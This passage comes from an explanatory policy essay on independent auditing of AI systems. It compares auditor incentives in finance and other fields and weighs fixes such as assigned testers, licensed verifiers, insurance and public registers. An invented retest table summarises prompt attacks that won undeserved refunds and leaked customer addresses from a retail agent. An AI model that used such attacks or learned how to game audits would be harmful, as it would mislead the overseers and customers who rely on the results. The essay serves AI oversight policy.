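| Financial audits | Restatements and bankruptcies | PCAOB inspectors | Investors, and occasionally the auditor | Most inspection findings |
| Gujarat's pollution audits | Pollution, if someone measured it again | The researchers' backcheckers | People living near the plants | Only in the researchers' study |
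| TRUSTe's seals | Junk email and spyware | The FTC, years later | Visitors to the websites | Very few |
| Card-security certificates | Breaches | The card networks' investigators, after a breach | Banks and the breached shop | Breaches were, but not the assessors' files |
| SOC 2 reports | Occasional breaches | Peer reviewers, whom the audit firm usually chooses | Customers | Only in confidential reports |
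| AIUC-1 | Incidents, often with an unclear cause | The insurance carrier, if it asks for records | The client, its customers and any insurer | The standard doesn't require it |

In every row, someone other than the checker bore most of the loss from a false pass, except when the US National Security Agency tested computer systems itself.

Having money at stake didn't protect the people who relied on a pass. CDO investors, for example, lost heavily because they couldn't see the adjustments behind the ratings. The best-documented improvements came when someone the client hadn't chosen produced a second result, as Gujarat's backcheckers, the PCAOB's inspectors and Egan-Jones all did. Proposals for AI are therefore more promising if they make such second results possible.

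### Assigned testers and a common fund

If AI testing worked like Gujarat's trial, a developer would apply for a test and an outside body would draw a name from a list of qualified testers. The tester would get a fixed fee from a fund that all developers pay into. In Gujarat, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, though the trial made two other changes besides assignment and the central fund.

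The largest developers could easily afford this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, loosely estimate that the most thorough audits would cost several million dollars a year. A bill now before Congress would apply its strictest rules only to companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. An audit costing $5 million a year would add 0.15 per cent to that spending. Testers have more to gain from a fund because, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out, many are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

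The main objection to assigning testers at random is that there are too few of them. Brundage and colleagues put the number of people working full time on frontier safety evaluation at a few hundred at most. If only three firms know how to attack a voice agent, a random draw will keep sending them back to the same clients. But a client still couldn't promise repeat business to a lenient firm or withhold it from a strict one. A firm could also hire specialists for the skills it lacks.

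Brundage and colleagues also consider industry levies and payment by insurers or business customers. They recommend more research before anyone settles on a method, because there is little evidence about which works.

### An inspector for the testers

Developers could also keep hiring their testers but have somebody inspect the testers' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could take away a bad auditor's accreditation. The best evidence for inspection is that foreign auditors open to PCAOB inspection gave their clients more unwelcome warnings.

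Inspectors can become weak, as the fall in PCAOB enforcement after its leadership changed suggests. An inspector of AI systems would also start without agreed rules on when an agent should pass.

An inspector could use backchecks and planted flaws to catch testers who lie. If a tester had faked one engagement in ten, a random sample of 29 engagements would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fake. The inspector could publish the results of these checks in full, so that outsiders would notice if the checks stopped.

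### Licensed verifiers and the bills in Congress

Under a third proposal, the government would set the safety outcome and license private organisations, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to judge whether developers achieve it. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do, and that competition will keep their methods up to date.

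In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put the idea into a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced a successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), with several changes to the rules for verifiers:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
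| Frontier developers that must hire a licensed verifier | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Who gets the verifier's report | The government | The government and the developer, at the same time |
| What the public can see | Reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests | The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days |
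| When a verifier loses its licence after approving inadequate safeguards | Always | Unless it had reported the problem and the developer didn't carry out an adequate remedy |

The bill also covers somewhat smaller developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. They would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor and developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result.

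Several of the bill's rules would help someone who relies on a verifier's report. The developer can't soften a report before the government sees it. Officials can order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings (a backcheck) or to see whether the developer has made recommended repairs (a retest). A verifier must tell the government within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

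The bill is weaker on routine retests. After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate, so it may be assessing a repair that hasn't been made yet. To get a licence, verifiers must have a procedure for assessing repairs, and they must report at least every six months, so some will probably check the repair later. A reader would still need to know whether a favourable opinion came before or after the repair.

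The standard is also vague. Under it, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could agree about the danger and still reach opposite verdicts if one expects the model to speed up cancer research a great deal and the other expects it to help only a little. A developer could then hire the more optimistic one.

The Institute for Law and AI's main objection is that developers would choose their own verifiers, which could let them shop for a lenient one. Fathom stresses that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work doesn't hold up. The threat is useful, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence under a similar system. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones, and leaves open whether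 there should be only one verifier. A single verifier would end the shopping, but it would have no rival whose stricter verdict might expose its leniency.

Neither text had become law when Congress returned from its summer break. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. One of the July bill's sponsors wanted a committee to take it up in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill's referral to two House committees as the latest action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that, as of 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor.

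States are trying the idea too. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it, according to the Institute for Law and AI. A California bill that would have shielded developers from liability failed this session. If the FRONTIER Act passed, states could no longer impose their own audits for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind the Act targets, so Illinois's yearly audits might end before the first one takes place.

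### Insurers with their own money at stake

The Institute for Law and AI would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that wrongly judged a developer safe would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a reason to hire strict testers. The institute adds that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains more from shared safety measures than any one homeowner does. An insurer covering several AI developers might likewise pay for better tests that none of them would fund alone.

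This is a better version of the argument AIUC's founders make, because the company that judges the risk would also bear the loss. The history of fire insurance gives it some support.

But insurers know much less about AI than about fire. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. Some are excluding AI from their policies altogether. CSIS also doubts that private insurers could absorb a catastrophe that hit many customers at once, and suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop.

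Insurers also get weak feedback on how well they price rare disasters. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. A fair premium would be at least $5 million, but a careless insurer that charged $2 million would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no claim in ten years. Its managers could look skilful for a decade, as the rating agencies did before 2008. If the policy paid at most $100 million, the insurer would have no more reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster than a $100 million one.

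Insurers may even prefer not to look for a client's weaknesses. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, draws on its writer's experience at a cyber-insurance firm to explain that an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing can face a negligence claim. Clients worry that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute.

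Supporters could reply that these problems justify combining insurance with outside testing. CSIS itself recommends licensed verifiers and a national database of AI incidents. Insurance also suits the furniture retailer's agent much better than a frontier model, because undeserved refunds are small and frequent, so an insurer that trusted a lenient tester would find out within months that the tester was lenient.

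### Holding testers liable

If customers could sue a tester over a false pass, the tester would risk losing more than the client's next fee. Financial auditors already face this liability in some cases. There is little evidence on how such liability would work for AI, and the banks' suit against Trustwave ended without a ruling.

Liability might make reports less useful. *Independent Evaluations*, from NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, cites a commenter who thought auditors facing liability should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions. A tester worried about liability would sign a statement that "these 20 attacks failed" but refuse to say anything about new ones.

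A narrower rule could reduce that problem by making testers liable for false statements about their own work, such as claiming to have run 500 attacks when they ran 50, but not for honest predictions that turned out to be wrong. Such a rule would have made BF Borgers liable, but not a competent tester whose client faced a new kind of attack.

Both House texts do the opposite. They would make a licensed verifier immune from suits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Someone who lost only money couldn't sue the verifier, even if it had lied. There is a case for some immunity, because a small non-profit couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work, but that immunity doesn't need to cover deliberate lies.

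### Changing testers

A rotation rule would require a developer to replace its tester every few years. A tester that knows a successor will soon attack the same agent has a reason to report what it finds. In South Korea, one sign of manipulated accounts disappeared in the year before the regulator assigned a new auditor.

If testers are rotated, each new one has to learn the system from scratch, and rotation does little to prevent opinion shopping if the developer picks the replacement. It could even make shopping easier by giving the developer a regular excuse to look for someone more lenient. Spanish companies succeeded at opinion shopping by changing audit firms.

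A developer could get most of the benefit by splitting the work between two testers. The original tester would replay its own attacks, since it knows how they worked, and a second tester, chosen by someone else, would run the fresh test. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, because a tester hoping for a job at the client has a reason to be lenient no matter who pays the fee.

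### Publishing every attempt and pass rate

In the earlier example, five secret attempts cut the insurer's confidence in a passing agent from 92 to 78 per cent. A public register could prevent that. The developer would enter each test before it began, and the tester would add the result, so outsiders could see when a test had no result.

Certifiers could also publish the share of applicants that pass. Suppose the insurer believes 70 per cent of agents are sound, and a certifier passes 980 of 1,000 applicants at the first attempt. Even if all 700 sound agents passed, at least 280 of the 980 certificates, or about 29 per cent, went to unsound ones. The insurer can work that out without seeing any tests. The certifier might answer that its applicants are better than average, but after the TRUSTe case it should have to show that.

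Developers have two reasonable objections to a register. Details of past failures could help attackers, and a company that tests itself often would seem worse than one that rarely does. A register can meet the first objection by giving the number and type of successful attacks without their wording. It can partly meet the second by leaving out tests that a company runs for its own use, provided the company never advertises them. A company that wants to show customers one result from an outside tester should have to show them all of that year's results from outside testers.

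This is probably the cheapest proposal because it needs no new regulator, but it works only if someone occasionally checks that the entries are true.

### Four levels of assurance

A register would tell outsiders that a test took place but not how deeply the tester looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Each level builds on the access below it and allows the auditor to claim more:

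| Level | Access | Evidence | An example of what the auditor may claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Use of several versions of the system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, limited red-teaming and some interviews | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The company may have concealed something, or the system may have abilities that only skilled prompting brings out |
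| AAL-2, moderate (several months) | Part of the system's inner workings, samples of training logs, incident records and records of decisions | Repeats of some company tests, extensive red-teaming, and a check that customers get the model that was tested | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own rule before release | Problems outside the sample, or sophisticated fraud |
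| AAL-3, high (several years) | All models, training data, relevant staff and internal safety messages | Continuous monitoring and review of big decisions as the company makes them | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Someone may have tampered with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | Hardware, buildings and tamper-evident records, for several independent teams | Surprise inspections, hardware checks and rewards for whistleblowers | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of cheating that no expert has thought of |

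An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though Brundage and colleagues stress that these are rough guesses. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and funders invested quickly. From AAL-3 upward, someone other than the audited company must pay. Several co-authors work for organisations that could do or use such audits, including METR and AIUC.

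METR's ten days with Claude Mythos 5.1 look closest to AAL-1. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but it couldn't use unreleased models directly. The retailer's first letter wouldn't meet even the lowest level.

A level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer's safeguards are terrible, so if a company advertises that it "completed an AAL-2 audit", a customer should ask what the auditor concluded.

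Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors to let companies fix problems before the results come out. That makes products safer sooner, but a published report could then describe only the repaired system. At any of the four levels, a reader would need a separate account of what failed at first and how the auditor retested it.

### Harms outside the scope

A thorough and independent audit can still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that badly designed schemes could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change how employers behaved.

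The FRONTIER Act is also narrow. It covers only catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that leaked a million customers' addresses might never come up in a verifier's report. That limit makes sense for a law about catastrophes, but customers could easily mistake a favourable report for a general endorsement, as visitors did with TRUSTe's seal.

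CDT's concern about protecting companies applies especially to laws that give certified companies a legal shield, as California's failed bill would have done. An injured customer would then be worse off because of a test they had never heard of. People who disputed card payments had a similar problem when banks used certificates against them in court.

In a companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), CDT accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more expertise. But it says that building tests that measure what they are supposed to remains notoriously difficult, and that experts disagree on the main risks. Changing who pays wouldn't solve either problem, but testers can at least describe exactly what they measured until someone does.

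### A model retest statement

The furniture retailer's tester could do that in about two pages. The statement below continues the invented example and adds some details. The third column gives the mistake each line should prevent.

| Line | What the tester writes | False inference it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | We tested version 4.2 of the customer-service agent, with the model and instructions listed in the annex. It could look up orders and request refunds of up to $200. | The result covers every product the retailer sells under this name. |
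| Attacks tried | We tried to obtain undeserved refunds and other customers' addresses by text chat in English. | The agent resists every kind of attack. |
| First test | From 5 to 9 October 2026, 20 of 500 attacks succeeded: 14 won refunds and 6 revealed addresses. | The agent was sound from the start. |
| Repairs | Ordinary software now approves refunds, and customers must enter a code before the agent can see an address. | The developers only blocked the wording of the 20 attacks. |
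| Retest | On 2 November, we replayed the 20 attacks ten times each. None succeeded. | One lucky replay proved the repair. |
| Fresh test | From 3 to 6 November, we ran 500 new attacks in 100 families of five. The developers hadn't seen them. None succeeded. | The agent resists only attacks that its developers knew about. |
| Control | The same 500 attacks succeeded 18 times against the version from before the repairs. | The new attacks failed because they were weak. |
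| What the numbers allow | A failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent is consistent with the fresh test if all the attacks were independent, or up to 3 per cent if each family works completely or not at all. | No successes means no risk. |
| Pass mark | Before the fresh test, we agreed that a single success would mean failure. | The tester chose the pass mark after seeing the result. |
| Number of attempts | The retailer reports one earlier test, by another firm in June, in which 31 of 500 attacks succeeded. We can't rule out others. | This was the agent's first and only test. |
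| Exclusions | We didn't test voice calls, other languages, dishonest staff or harmful advice. | The agent is safe in general. |
| Payer and other ties | The retailer chose us and paid $40,000, whatever the result. It also paid us $15,000 this year for staff training. We earn nothing from its insurance. | The tester had no reason to please the retailer. |
| Expiry | This statement expires on 6 February 2027. | An agent that passed once will keep passing. |
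| Changes that void it | It ends early if the retailer changes the model, instructions, tools, data sources or refund limit. | The agent in use today is the one we tested. |
| Later failures | If an attack of a kind we tested succeeds before the expiry date, we will record it here and keep this page public. | No agent with a valid certificate has ever failed. |

Most of these lines take almost no extra work, because the tester already has the information. The fresh test and the control take much more. The control shows the insurer that the 500 new attacks could expose the old weakness, but those attacks might still miss a different weakness that the repairs introduced.

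Two lines, the number of attempts and changes to the model, depend on the retailer's honesty. A public register would help with the first. For the second, Brundage and colleagues mention an early project called stampr-AI, which sends a model requests from outside to look for changes in its "fingerprint". A tool like that might detect that a provider had replaced the model without telling the retailer before the next quarterly test did.

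The retailer may not want to publish its statement, because it would disclose 51 successful attacks in two tests while a competitor with a worse agent could put a badge on its website and disclose none. Few companies will volunteer for that comparison. An insurer could solve this by requiring the same statement from every company that applies for cover, so the competitor would also have to report its first test result.
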